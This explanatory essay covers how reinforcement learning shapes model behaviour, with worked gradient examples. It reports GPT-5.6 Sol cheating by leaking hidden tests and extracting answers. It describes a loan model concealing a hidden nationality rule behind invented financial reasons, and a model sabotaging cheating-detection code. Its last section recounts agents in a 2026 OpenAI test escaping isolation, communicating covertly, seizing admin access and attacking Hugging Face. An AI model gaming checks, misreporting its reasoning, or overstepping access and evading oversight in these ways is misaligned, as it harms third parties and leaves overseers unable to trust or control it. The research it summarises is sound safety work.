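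Students can do better than their teachers when they already have the knowledge and the teacher's errors are hard to copy, so these results don't support a fixed cap at the judge's level. The evidence is much less encouraging for long reinforcement learning runs against a fixed, weaker judge, which is closer to how people would have to train a system that knows more than they do.

### A current case: measuring GPT-5.6 Sol

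Errors in a score also make it hard to tell how capable a finished model is. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

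METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends enormously on how these attempts are counted:

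| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model at this level. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

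METR therefore relied on other evidence, including results that OpenAI shared and the general trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The measurements show that a comparison with human performance can be off by a factor of more than 20 when the check has flaws a model can exploit, even though a program scores every task. They don't show why GPT-5.6 Sol cheats. Training may have rewarded similar tricks, but METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

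METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less cheating, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The rate of detected cheating is also a proxy, and if developers keep adjusting their training until that rate falls, it may no longer reflect how often models actually cheat.

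## What training does to behaviour it does not reward

A flawed check can strengthen behaviour that developers don't want, such as leaking the answers to a hidden test. But most of what a model does isn't scored by any check. Training on mathematics problems may reward only the final answer, not the remarks and false starts before it, and it doesn't test how the model would treat an angry customer. Training can weaken unscored behaviour, strengthen it or leave it nearly unchanged, depending largely on how common the behaviour is and what other behaviour it occurs with.

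### The expected push on each behaviour

Take one situation in which a model chooses among several behaviours. The model has an adjustable number θₖ, called a logit, for each behaviour k, and the logits determine the probabilities:

pₖ = exp(θₖ) / Σ exp(θⱼ)

If rₖ is the average reward of attempts that include behaviour k, the average reward over all attempts is J = Σ pⱼrⱼ. Raising θₖ by a tiny amount ε raises the probability of behaviour k by εpₖ(1 − pₖ) and lowers that of every other behaviour j by εpₖpⱼ. The average reward therefore changes by

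εpₖ(1 − pₖ)rₖ − Σ εpₖpⱼrⱼ = εpₖ(rₖ − J)

where the sum on the left leaves out k itself. Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its effect on J, so

expected step on θₖ = pₖ(rₖ − J)

The training program multiplies this by the learning rate, a small number that sets how far each update goes. Barzdukas and colleagues used an equation of the same form for whole patterns of behaviour. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives that equation with an extra term for the penalty on moving away from the starting model.

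Suppose three behaviours have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first earns a reward of 1. Then J is 0.5, and the steps are

0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.25

0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.15

0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.10

In next-token training, by contrast, the step on a continuation's logit is 1 − p if the text shows that continuation and −p if it doesn't, where p is the probability the model gives it. If three behaviours have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the text shows the first, the steps are +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2.

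The difference matters most when there is more than one good answer. If the second behaviour also earns a reward of 1, J rises to 0.8, and reinforcement learning strengthens both good answers, moving the logits by +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16. Next-token training on an example of the first still lowers the second's logit by 0.3, however good the second is. Over a whole data set, the average change to a continuation's logit is the share of examples that show it minus the probability the model gives it, so training keeps lowering the logit of a good answer that never appears in the data.

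### Five cases

The formula gives different results for behaviour that earns nothing, behaviour that goes along with success, and behaviour that training never has occasion to score:

| Behaviour | Example | Expected step on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| A common rival of the rewarded behaviour | p = 0.3, r = 0, J = 0.5 | −0.15 |
| A rare rival | p = 0.001, r = 0, J = 0.5 | −0.0005 |
| One that accompanies success | p = 0.3, r = 0.7, J = 0.5 | +0.06 |
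| One that earns the same as all the others in use | p = 0.3, r = J | 0 |
| One in a situation that training never samples | no attempts to score | none of its own |

Training quickly suppresses a common competing behaviour because it appears often and fails each time. But a behaviour with a probability of 0.001 per attempt appears in fewer than 2% of groups of 16 attempts, so most updates contain no example of it.

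The rare behaviour still becomes less likely, because the rewarded behaviour's logit is rising and probabilities have to add up to 1. But it declines by a much smaller factor than a common unrewarded behaviour does. For example, the rewarded behaviour might start at 50%, a common unrewarded one at 49.9% and the rare one at 0.1%. When the rewarded behaviour reaches 99%, the equations put the common unrewarded one at about 1%, a fiftieth of its original share, and the rare one at about 0.02%, a fifth of its original share. The rare behaviour's logit has barely changed, so the behaviour can become more likely again if something later lowers the rewarded behaviour's logit.

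Training can make a behaviour that accompanies success more common even if it doesn't contribute to that success. Suppose a model starts 30% of its attempts with a remark about working carefully, and those attempts succeed 70% of the time, compared with 50% overall. Training strengthens the remark if it leads the model to choose a better method, or if the model chooses the remark and method together as one pattern. If the model has already chosen its method and the remark changes nothing, attempts using that method succeed equally often with or without the remark, so on average training has no direct effect on it. The remark may still become more common, because some of the same parameters produce both it and the good method.

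When every behaviour still in use earns the same average reward, none has an expected advantage, and chance determines which ones an update favours. If two behaviours each succeed 80% of the time and each accounts for 8 of 16 attempts, their success rates in that group will typically differ by around 20 percentage points by chance, and the update favours whichever did better. Over many updates their shares can drift, and one behaviour may nearly disappear without ever having been worse. If both always succeed, the drift stops because every attempt earns the average reward. While some failing behaviour remains, the more common of two equally good behaviours grows relative to the other, as the simulations of well-intentioned and badly intentioned patterns showed.

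A habit can also survive by being too common, because training can't favour answers without the habit until the model produces some. Suppose a model pads 90% of its answers with a useless paragraph, and the developers subtract 0.01 from the reward of each padded answer. A padded answer's reward is then only 0.001 below the average, since most answers are padded, and the expected step is about −0.0009. At 99% it would be about −0.0001.

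### Whether weight decay removes the rest

Weight decay might seem to clear away anything that training has stopped using, because it multiplies every parameter by slightly less than 1 at each step. For a parameter that nothing else maintains,

factor left = (1 − learning rate × decay)^steps

The result depends heavily on the kind of training:

| Illustrative setting | Learning rate | Decay | Steps | Factor left |
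|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.999 |
| Pre-training | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.05 |

In the first setting, an unused parameter keeps 99.9% of its size. Shrinking it to 5% would take about 30 million steps. Cheng and colleagues used this learning rate for 200 steps in their main experiments, far too few for weight decay to matter.

In pre-training, weight decay can shrink an unused parameter a great deal, but developers usually lower the learning rate as a run goes on, so the parameter shrinks less than the table suggests. The calculation also applies only to parameters, and most parameters contribute to many behaviours at once. The gradient rebuilds the parameters that rewarded behaviour needs, so an unrewarded habit that depends on them can survive too.

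Many developers also penalise a model during training for moving away from the starting model. This penalty preserves the starting model's habits, including unrewarded ones, unless changing them increases the reward by more than the penalty.

### Which strategies survive training on mathematics

Cheng and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning affects the different ways a model can solve a problem. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. At each step, the model being trained attempted 512 problems 16 times each.

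To explain the results, they model an answer as two choices: first a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebra, then an answer that follows from it. A strategy is valid for a problem if it can lead to a correct answer. Each new problem overlaps to some degree with each training problem, measured by a number c that compares how the model represents the two. In this model,

new weight of a strategy ∝ old weight × product over training problems of (share after training / share before)^c

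If training triples a strategy's share on one problem and the overlap is 0.5, the strategy's weight on the new problem rises by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Weak overlaps can add up. If training triples the share on each of 100 problems and each has an overlap of only 0.01, the weight on the new problem triples. If every overlap is zero, the weight stays the same.

The main theorem describes where this ends. For a new problem, add up the overlaps of all the training problems on which each strategy is valid, and call the total the strategy's support. After training has run its course, with a very small penalty on moving away from the base model, only the strategies with the most support remain. Among those, the base model's preferences are unchanged:

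share after training = base share / total base share of the surviving strategies

Suppose a base model uses algebra on 50% of its attempts at a new problem, search on 30% and a diagram on 20%. If training supports algebra and diagrams equally, and both more than search, the model ends up using algebra on 71% of attempts and a diagram on 29%, and it stops using search. The model has improved if the new problem can only be solved with a diagram, but it always fails if the problem needs search, even though training never penalised search on this problem.

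The theorem assumes that training changes only the final choice, not how the model represents problems, and that the representations of the training problems are independent of one another. Two real strategies would also rarely tie exactly. Even a very small penalty matters, because without it only the valid strategies that were most common at the start survive.

Actual training narrowed the model's strategies much less than this limit suggests. Cheng and colleagues took 240 questions from six tests and sampled 16 answers to each from Qwen before and after training. A language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped answers that used the same one. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). It fell on all six tests, and most on programming, although this version of the model had trained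 only on mathematics. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies in its 16 answers, and the trained model used one of them in all 16.

Training also brought out strategies absent from the base model's samples. Of the trained model's 3,840 answers, 487 (12.7%) used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another programming question, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves the search range.

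The base model may already have used these strategies occasionally. A strategy it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers, and one it uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance. A second set of 16 base answers would help show how often strategies absent from the first set appear without any training. The 12.7% shows that training can make an uncommon strategy common, but not that it creates new ones.

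The same process can raise or lower pass@N, as results after training on mathematics show:

| Test and model | One attempt, before and after | 1,024 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |

BoxNet is a puzzle task on which the base models rarely succeed. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, it solved 67% of the BoxNet puzzles within 1,024 attempts. The AIME changes are less certain because each competition has 30 problems, so a change of 6.7 percentage points is a difference of two problems.

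Cheng and colleagues show that pass@N for large N depends mostly on problems with a success rate near 1/N. If training raises the chance of success on such a problem from 0.02% to 0.06%, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 19% to 46%. If training suppresses the only strategy that works, the model is unlikely to solve the problem in that many attempts. Either change can happen without the model gaining or losing any strategy entirely. This helps explain why Yue and colleagues saw pass@N fall, while ProRL reported gains from longer training.

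### Reasoning that a model may no longer need

Reinforcement learning usually scores a model's final answer but not its written reasoning. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that some of this reasoning is left over from earlier training. It may have accompanied correct answers at one stage, and nothing removed it once the model could answer correctly without it.

The evidence comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide on loan applications. Each application listed the person's age, gender, education, job, nationality, income and expenses. The prompt asked the model to judge whether the applicant would repay, but a hidden rule rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. An answer could earn up to 2 points for following the rule and up to 1 more for using the right format.

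The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned the applicant's nationality in 43.9% of its answers, about as often as before training (42.8%), and mostly when restating the application. Its stated reasons were financial, and they changed to suit the decision. For example, it called it a minor concern that a Canadian spent $1,090 a year more than he earned, but cited a high risk of default for an otherwise identical American.

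Andy Arditi, one of the researchers, then tested whether the model still needed the reasoning by forcing it to give its recommendation immediately. It followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model kept between half and two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* concludes that the model could mostly apply the rule internally, and attributes the rest of the drop to the unfamiliar format.

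But another test suggests that the written reasoning did affect the recommendations. The researchers took 1,200 answers in which the reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the applicant's nationality in the prompt, and kept the reasoning as it was. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, although the rule now required the opposite. If the reasoning had no effect, nearly all of them should have changed.

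The tests suggest that the model can often apply the rule without the text, but follows the text when it is there. The financial story misstates the reason for the decision, yet it helps carry the decision from the start of the answer to the end. "Vestigial" therefore seems too strong for this example, since it describes the story's content better than the story's effect on the answer.

The gradient formula also helps explain why the model never learned to state the rule. Before training, it almost never gave nationality as a reason, so training had little to strengthen. With other hidden rules, the researchers compared how often the untrained model was right when it used the relevant attribute in its reasoning and when it didn't. After training, the model tended to cite the attribute more often if using it had been associated with correct answers, and less often if it had been associated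 with wrong ones. The changes were mostly small, and the researchers found it hard to judge when a piece of reasoning really relied on an attribute.

A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* thought that a penalty on length would remove most useless reasoning. The author agreed that it probably would, but warned that it could also teach models to pack reasoning into fewer words in ways that people can't read. The loan experiment had no length penalty and set weight decay to zero.

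### How much backtracking helps

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Actually" and try another approach. Much of this seems to make no difference to the answer, although it looks like a skill that reinforcement learning teaches. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied three models with 32 billion parameters. In about 87% of attempts, the models considered only one answer but proposed it around eight times. Changing an internal signal related to confidence shortened the reasoning while accuracy stayed similar.

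*Backtracking is Decorative* tested the effect of backtracking more directly. It identified an internal signal that drives the decision to change course before the model writes the interrupting word. Removing the signal roughly halved the rate of backtracking but didn't change how often the models were right. The result held for several families of models, in mathematics and other reasoning.

In one model, the researchers traced four parts of the mechanism, three of which the base model already had: a sensor, a part that evaluates whether the reasoning is on track, and a part that outputs the interrupting word. Reinforcement learning added the fourth, which combines the first two. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) similarly found that a direction in a model's internal activity that produces backtracking after later training already exists in the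 base model. Strengthening this direction in the base model did not make it backtrack, so the later training had put an existing direction to a new use.

*BODHI* (2026) offers some evidence that backtracking can be useful. It inserted an irrelevant step into a model's reasoning and tested whether the model still reached the right answer. In four models, versions trained by reinforcement learning recovered more often than versions trained on another model's answers, with improvements of 4.18% to 29.09%. The versions trained by reinforcement learning were also better at backing out of dead ends in mazes.

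The findings are compatible. On an ordinary problem, the model is often already using the right approach or is unlikely to find it, so backtracking less makes little difference. When someone has planted a mistake, the model has to backtrack. Removing the signal also left about half the backtracking in place, which may have included the instances that help. Training gives the model no incentive to drop a habit that occasionally helps and that the reward does not penalise, even if most instances of it achieve nothing.

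### Learning to cheat from honest answers

If training strengthens whatever accompanies success, it might teach cheating even when every rewarded answer is honest. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* set out to produce this effect. GPT-4o-mini worked on simple programming problems, each with a set of tests that included one wrong test. To pass them all, a program had to treat the wrong test as a special case. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and the model cheated this way 28% of the time.

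The researchers then generated ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and checked them with a language model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They trained one version of the model on these examples with the prompt that encouraged cheating, and another with a neutral prompt in its place, as though the model had written the same answers without being encouraged to cheat.

On new problems of the same kind, the version with the original prompt cheated less than before, as one would expect after training on honest answers, but the version with the neutral prompt cheated more.

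The answers were honest, but the reasoning before them still showed the influence of the original prompt. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one was wrong. Next-token training treated every word of this reasoning as a target. The average step on a behaviour is its share of the training examples minus the model's own probability of producing it, which suggests how cheating could rise. Suppose that, under the neutral prompt, the model would state an intention to pass the tests 10% of the time and answer honestly 90% of the time. The step towards stating the intention is then 0.32 − 0.10 = +0.22, while the step towards honest answers is only 1 − 0.90 = +0.10.

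On this account, a model that already cheats a lot should become more honest, because it has more to learn from the honest answers. The researchers saw this when they trained other models on the same examples. Cheating fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, but rose in GPT-4o. In every model, though, training with the neutral prompt led to more cheating than training with the original one.

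Commenters disagreed about what the experiment shows. One pointed out that training on written reasoning clearly strengthens that line of reasoning, but not necessarily the internal process that produced it. The gradient favours whatever change most easily makes the same words more likely, and that change may strengthen a different process. Several commenters wanted a version trained on the programs alone, to test whether the reasoning was responsible for the result. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable.

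They also said this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. The experiment shows that correct labels on final answers are not always enough to prevent cheating, but it generated answers under one prompt and trained on them under another, and it covered only one kind of programming task.

### Behaviour in situations that training never sampled

In all these experiments, training included the kind of situation in which the behaviour appeared. Training can change behaviour in an entirely different kind of situation only by changing parameters that the model uses in both.

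One of the clearest examples is the emergent misalignment described earlier, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, none of which discussed ethics or gave advice. On a selection of open questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* illustrates the effect with a user who says they are bored and a model that suggests trying expired medicines.

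The overlap formula shows how a narrow data set could have such a wide effect, since Cheng and colleagues derive the same relation for fine-tuning on examples. Suppose each of 6,000 examples has an overlap of only 0.001 with a question about ethics, and training doubles the relative weight of a malicious pattern on each. The weight of that pattern on the ethics question then rises by

2^(6,000 × 0.001) = 2⁶ = 64 times

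These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the overlaps in GPT-4o. The formula also doesn't explain why insecure code should share a pattern with bad advice. The inherited characters discussed earlier are one possible explanation.

A November 2025 study by Anthropic found a similar spread from reinforcement learning. Researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training environments where such cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in tests that had nothing to do with the reward. When asked to work on a project for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but some of the misalignment remained on longer tasks with tools. When the researchers told the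 model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the bad behaviour spread much less.

That study is closer to how developers train assistants than the insecure-code study is, though the researchers had made cheating more likely by supplying the documents. It also shows that good behaviour can fail to carry over, because safety training on conversations changed the model's behaviour more reliably in conversations than in work with tools.

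Changes in situations that training didn't sample can be less dramatic. Cheng and colleagues also tested whether their models still refused harmful requests after two kinds of training on mathematics, neither of which rewarded agreeing to such requests. Reinforcement learning lowered Qwen's score on WildGuardTest, one test of refusals, from 74.0% to 66.3% and Gemma's from 77.1% to 75.9%. Training on written solutions to mathematics problems lowered Qwen's score to 24.5% and Gemma's to 48.9%.

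One explanation for the difference, based on their theory, is that reinforcement learning strengthens every valid strategy the model already uses, while training on written solutions strengthens only the strategies in those solutions. The comparison isn't a clean test of this, though, because the learning rate for training on solutions was 50 times that for reinforcement learning. The models trained on solutions also scored exactly zero on some knowledge tests, which suggests that they were failing to give answers in the expected form.

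Other abilities improved in some cases and declined in others. Reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems lowered Qwen's score on a tool-use test from 30.9% to 22.7%, but raised Gemma's from 43.3% to 52.6%. On a test of answering questions in conversation, Qwen rose from 11.8% to 53.6%. Knowing what training rewarded was therefore not enough to predict even whether a score would rise or fall.

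### Removing a habit and keeping it out

Developers can train directly against an unwanted habit. He et al. tested how well this works and whether the habit returns. They first taught two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint in the prompt, even when the hint was wrong. They measured cheating as how often a model switched to a wrong answer when the hint pointed to it, counting only questions the model had answered correctly without a hint.

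They then tried several ways to remove the habit. One was to train the model on correct answers to questions with misleading hints, and another was to reward correct answers to such questions through ordinary reinforcement learning. Their own method, PEARL, also uses reinforcement learning, but starts some attempts partway through a saved answer in which the model was cheating, so the model has to recover to earn the reward.

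The gradient formula predicts that once ordinary training has made cheating rare, it will do little to change what the model does after it starts to cheat, because few attempts reach that point. PEARL addresses this gap by putting the model directly in situations where it has already started to cheat.

After removing the habit, the researchers trained the models on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning that had nothing to do with hints. On GPT-OSS-20B, some of the cheating came back:

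| Method | Cheating after removal | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|
| Training on correct answers | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| PEARL | 1.7% | 3.8% |

Before removal, the rate was 70.3%, so each method removed most of the cheating, and most of it did not return. The original model switched to the wrong answer 26.1% of the time even before the researchers taught it to cheat. The figures come from 200 questions, of which the models got fewer than 60% right without hints. The rise from 6.0% to 11.5% therefore amounts to about five questions, and the rise for PEARL to two or three.

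The odds of cheating roughly doubled under all three methods. PEARL ended with the lowest rate mainly because it started with the lowest, not because the later training affected it less. On Qwen3-4B, the rate rose from 1.4% to 3.8% after PEARL and from 3.6% to 4.2% after training on correct answers, which narrowed the gap between them from 2.2 percentage points to 0.4.

The researchers also retrained the models on examples of cheating to see how easily the habit would return, and it returned under every method. PEARL was the most resistant on GPT-OSS-20B, but on Qwen3-4B, training on correct answers was more resistant than PEARL once the retraining used 2,000 examples of cheating.

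A separate experiment tested PEARL against emergent misalignment. After the misalignment was removed, GPT-OSS-20B was retrained on up to 18,000 of the examples that had caused it. The misalignment rate rose by as much as 30% when other methods had been used for the removal, but hardly at all with PEARL. This is stronger evidence for starting attempts partway through bad answers than the small differences in the multiple-choice experiment.

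A low cheating rate can also be misleading. One method pushed Qwen3-4B directly away from examples of cheating. The model's cheating rate fell to 0.3%, but so did its accuracy on questions with hints, because it could no longer produce coherent answers. Research from 2024 showed that habits researchers deliberately plant in a model can survive safety training. Developers therefore need to recheck for unwanted habits after each later round of training, and to check that the model can still perform its tasks.

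## Whether training covers the situations a more capable system can reach

Developers who have trained a bad habit out of a model know how it behaves in the situations they used for training and testing. Users will give it other tasks, and a more capable model can also get into situations that earlier models never reached. How well good behaviour in training predicts good behaviour in use depends partly on how much the mix of situations changes.

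### What a low failure rate guarantees

Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of the situations that training samples. Write p(s) for how often situation s comes up in training, q(s) for how often it comes up in use, and f(s) for the system's chance of failing in it. If no situation is more than k times as frequent in use as in training, then

failure rate in use = Σ q(s)f(s) ≤ k × Σ p(s)f(s) = k × failure rate in training

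With k = 50, the system fails at most 5% of the time. It reaches 5% only if all its failures fall in situations that became 50 times as frequent. For example, a coding assistant might fail on half the tasks in one old programming language and on nothing else. If that language makes up 0.2% of its training tasks, it fails 0.1% of the time in training. At a bank where the language makes up 10% of the work, it fails 5% of the time.

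There is no such bound for a situation that training never sampled, because p(s) is zero and no value of k is large enough. If 2% of use consists of such situations, we can only guarantee a failure rate below 5% + 2% = 7%, which allows for the system failing in every one of them. It might handle them all well, but that depends on how it generalises.

Developers also have to estimate the failure rate from a finite number of tests. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a thousand tests without a failure, the rate could therefore still be 0.3%, which a 50-fold shift could raise to 15%.

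### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

This calculation treats the mix of situations as fixed, but a system's own actions affect what it meets next. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed the problem for systems that learn by imitation in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Their learner trains on the states that an expert visits during a task of T steps, and its average chance of a mistake in those states is ε per step. Each step can cost at most 1. A mistake may take the learner somewhere the expert never went, where it has no training and may go wrong at every remaining step. In the worst case,

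extra cost ≤ T²ε

With T = 100 steps and an average error rate of ε = 0.001 per step, the learner can lose up to 10 steps on average. The chances of a mistake at each step add up to 0.1. If all of that risk falls on the first step, the learner has a 10% chance of losing all 100 steps, which is an average loss of 10. If the risk is the same at every step, the average loss is about 4.9 steps. A learner that recovered immediately from each mistake would lose 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps on average.

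In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner attempts the task itself, an expert labels each state it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on those labels before trying again. Here ε is the learner's error rate in the states that it reaches itself, and

extra cost ≤ uTε

where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When u = 1, the bound is 0.1 steps, a hundredth of the earlier figure. But if one mistake can ruin the whole task, u is 100 and the bound goes back up to 10. Training on the learner's own states helps much less when even an expert couldn't undo the damage.

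Reinforcement learning already has part of this advantage, since it trains a model on its own attempts. PEARL, which starts some attempts partway through an answer in which the model was cheating, adds states that a well-behaved model rarely reaches by itself. Neither method covers states that the model can reach only with more skill or freedom than it had in training.

### How capability changes what a system meets

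People give more capable systems longer tasks. A situation that comes up once in 10,000 steps appears in 0.2% of 20-step tasks but 39% of 5,000-step tasks. More capable systems also get more tools and permissions, which can interact in ways nobody has tried. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

A more capable system can also succeed at actions that always failed for weaker ones, and reinforcement learning rewards actions according to their results. Suppose a model tries to get around an access control in one attempt out of 1,000, and half of all its attempts earn a reward of 1. While the model lacks the skill to get around the control, those attempts earn nothing and the gradient formula, p(r − J), gives an expected step of −0.0005, so training barely discourages them. Once they start to succeed, and if the grader gives them a reward of 1, the step becomes +0.0005, and training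 favours the behaviour even though the developers haven't changed the reward function.

The effect is larger on a task that has no legitimate solution. If only getting around the control earns a reward, training strengthens only that behaviour. Many reinforcement learning methods divide each attempt's advantage by the spread of rewards within its group. In a group of 16 attempts with one success, that success gets almost four times the weight it would get if half the group had succeeded. Developers use this scaling to help models learn from rare successes on hard problems, but it reinforces a rare exploit just as strongly.

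Good behaviour from weaker systems during training is hard to interpret. A system that never broke into a computer may have been unwilling to do so, or it may have been unable to.

### The opportunity that developers can't rehearse

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training can never include a real opportunity to escape human control. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky points out that developers can't let a dangerous system act and then adjust its parameters if it kills its operators. They have to train it under safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes this as a gap between "before", when a failed system can't stop people from correcting it, and "after", when it can. The book compares the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

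Their argument depends on the consequences being real. Developers can place a system in a scenario where it seems able to copy itself to another computer or switch off its monitoring. If the opportunity is fake, the scenario differs from the real situation in a way the system might detect. If the opportunity is real and the system takes it, developers may be unable to correct the mistake with a later update. In the bounds above, the real situation has a frequency of zero in training, and u is as large as it can be.

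The argument about rehearsal shows that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour at that moment, but it doesn't show that the system would behave badly. To argue that it would, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on their other claim, that training doesn't rule out aims that look like the intended ones until circumstances change. Someone who thinks training usually produces roughly the intended aims can accept the argument about rehearsal and still expect the system to turn the opportunity down.

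The three main replies are that capability grows gradually enough for developers to correct each system using experience with the last, that realistic simulations can replace the real situation, and that good behaviour learned elsewhere will carry over. Events in 2026 are relevant to all three.

### Training each system on what the last one met

If capability grows in small steps, no system faces a completely new set of situations. Suppose each generation meets any given situation at most 50 times as often as the previous one did, and retraining brings the failure rate back to 0.1% every time. The rate then never goes above 5%. If developers skip one round of retraining, the bound becomes 50 × 50 × 0.1% = 250%, which is above 100% and so doesn't limit the failure rate. This argument therefore assumes that developers notice new failures and fix them before the next step.

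The Hugging Face incident is a good test of that assumption. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI says that agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and that it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

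The behaviour had developed in steps, as we would expect if the reply is right. On 8 May, an agent in a training run couldn't reach the files that its task required and tried to get internet access through a shared internal service. Four days later, another agent left a note on that service asking other agents for a missing file. By late May, agents had reached the internet this way, and around the same time an internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden access. An alert on 27 June led staff to similar activity in a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

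Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had about two months between the first attempt and the attack, so capability grew slowly enough for someone to see the attack coming. Its incident managers didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered. The early July repair closed the specific routes that agents had used, but the models still tended to look for such routes.

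OpenAI's review of its training runs suggests that training had not covered the situation and had rewarded the behaviour. The company found that agents had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings during one of the runs behind the internal model, especially when the expected tools were missing or broken. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gained administrator access to the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. In another, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it and was also rewarded.

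The message board was less familiar. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they generalised from this to improvised channels. Some agents had already used such channels in training, which had reinforced the behaviour. During one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. Training had therefore covered most of the elements separately, but nothing like 1,200 agents using them together for days.

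Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part in the incident. Of the 898 tasks in the set, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of events. The combination may have been rare, but a large share of the tasks, 22%, were unsolved, and the company says that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution.

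OpenAI's investigation describes the agents as looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think most of the attack was meant to find out how the automated scorer worked. Either way, the agents were pursuing a passing score, and some joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Checking OpenAI's account of training was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder reports that these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

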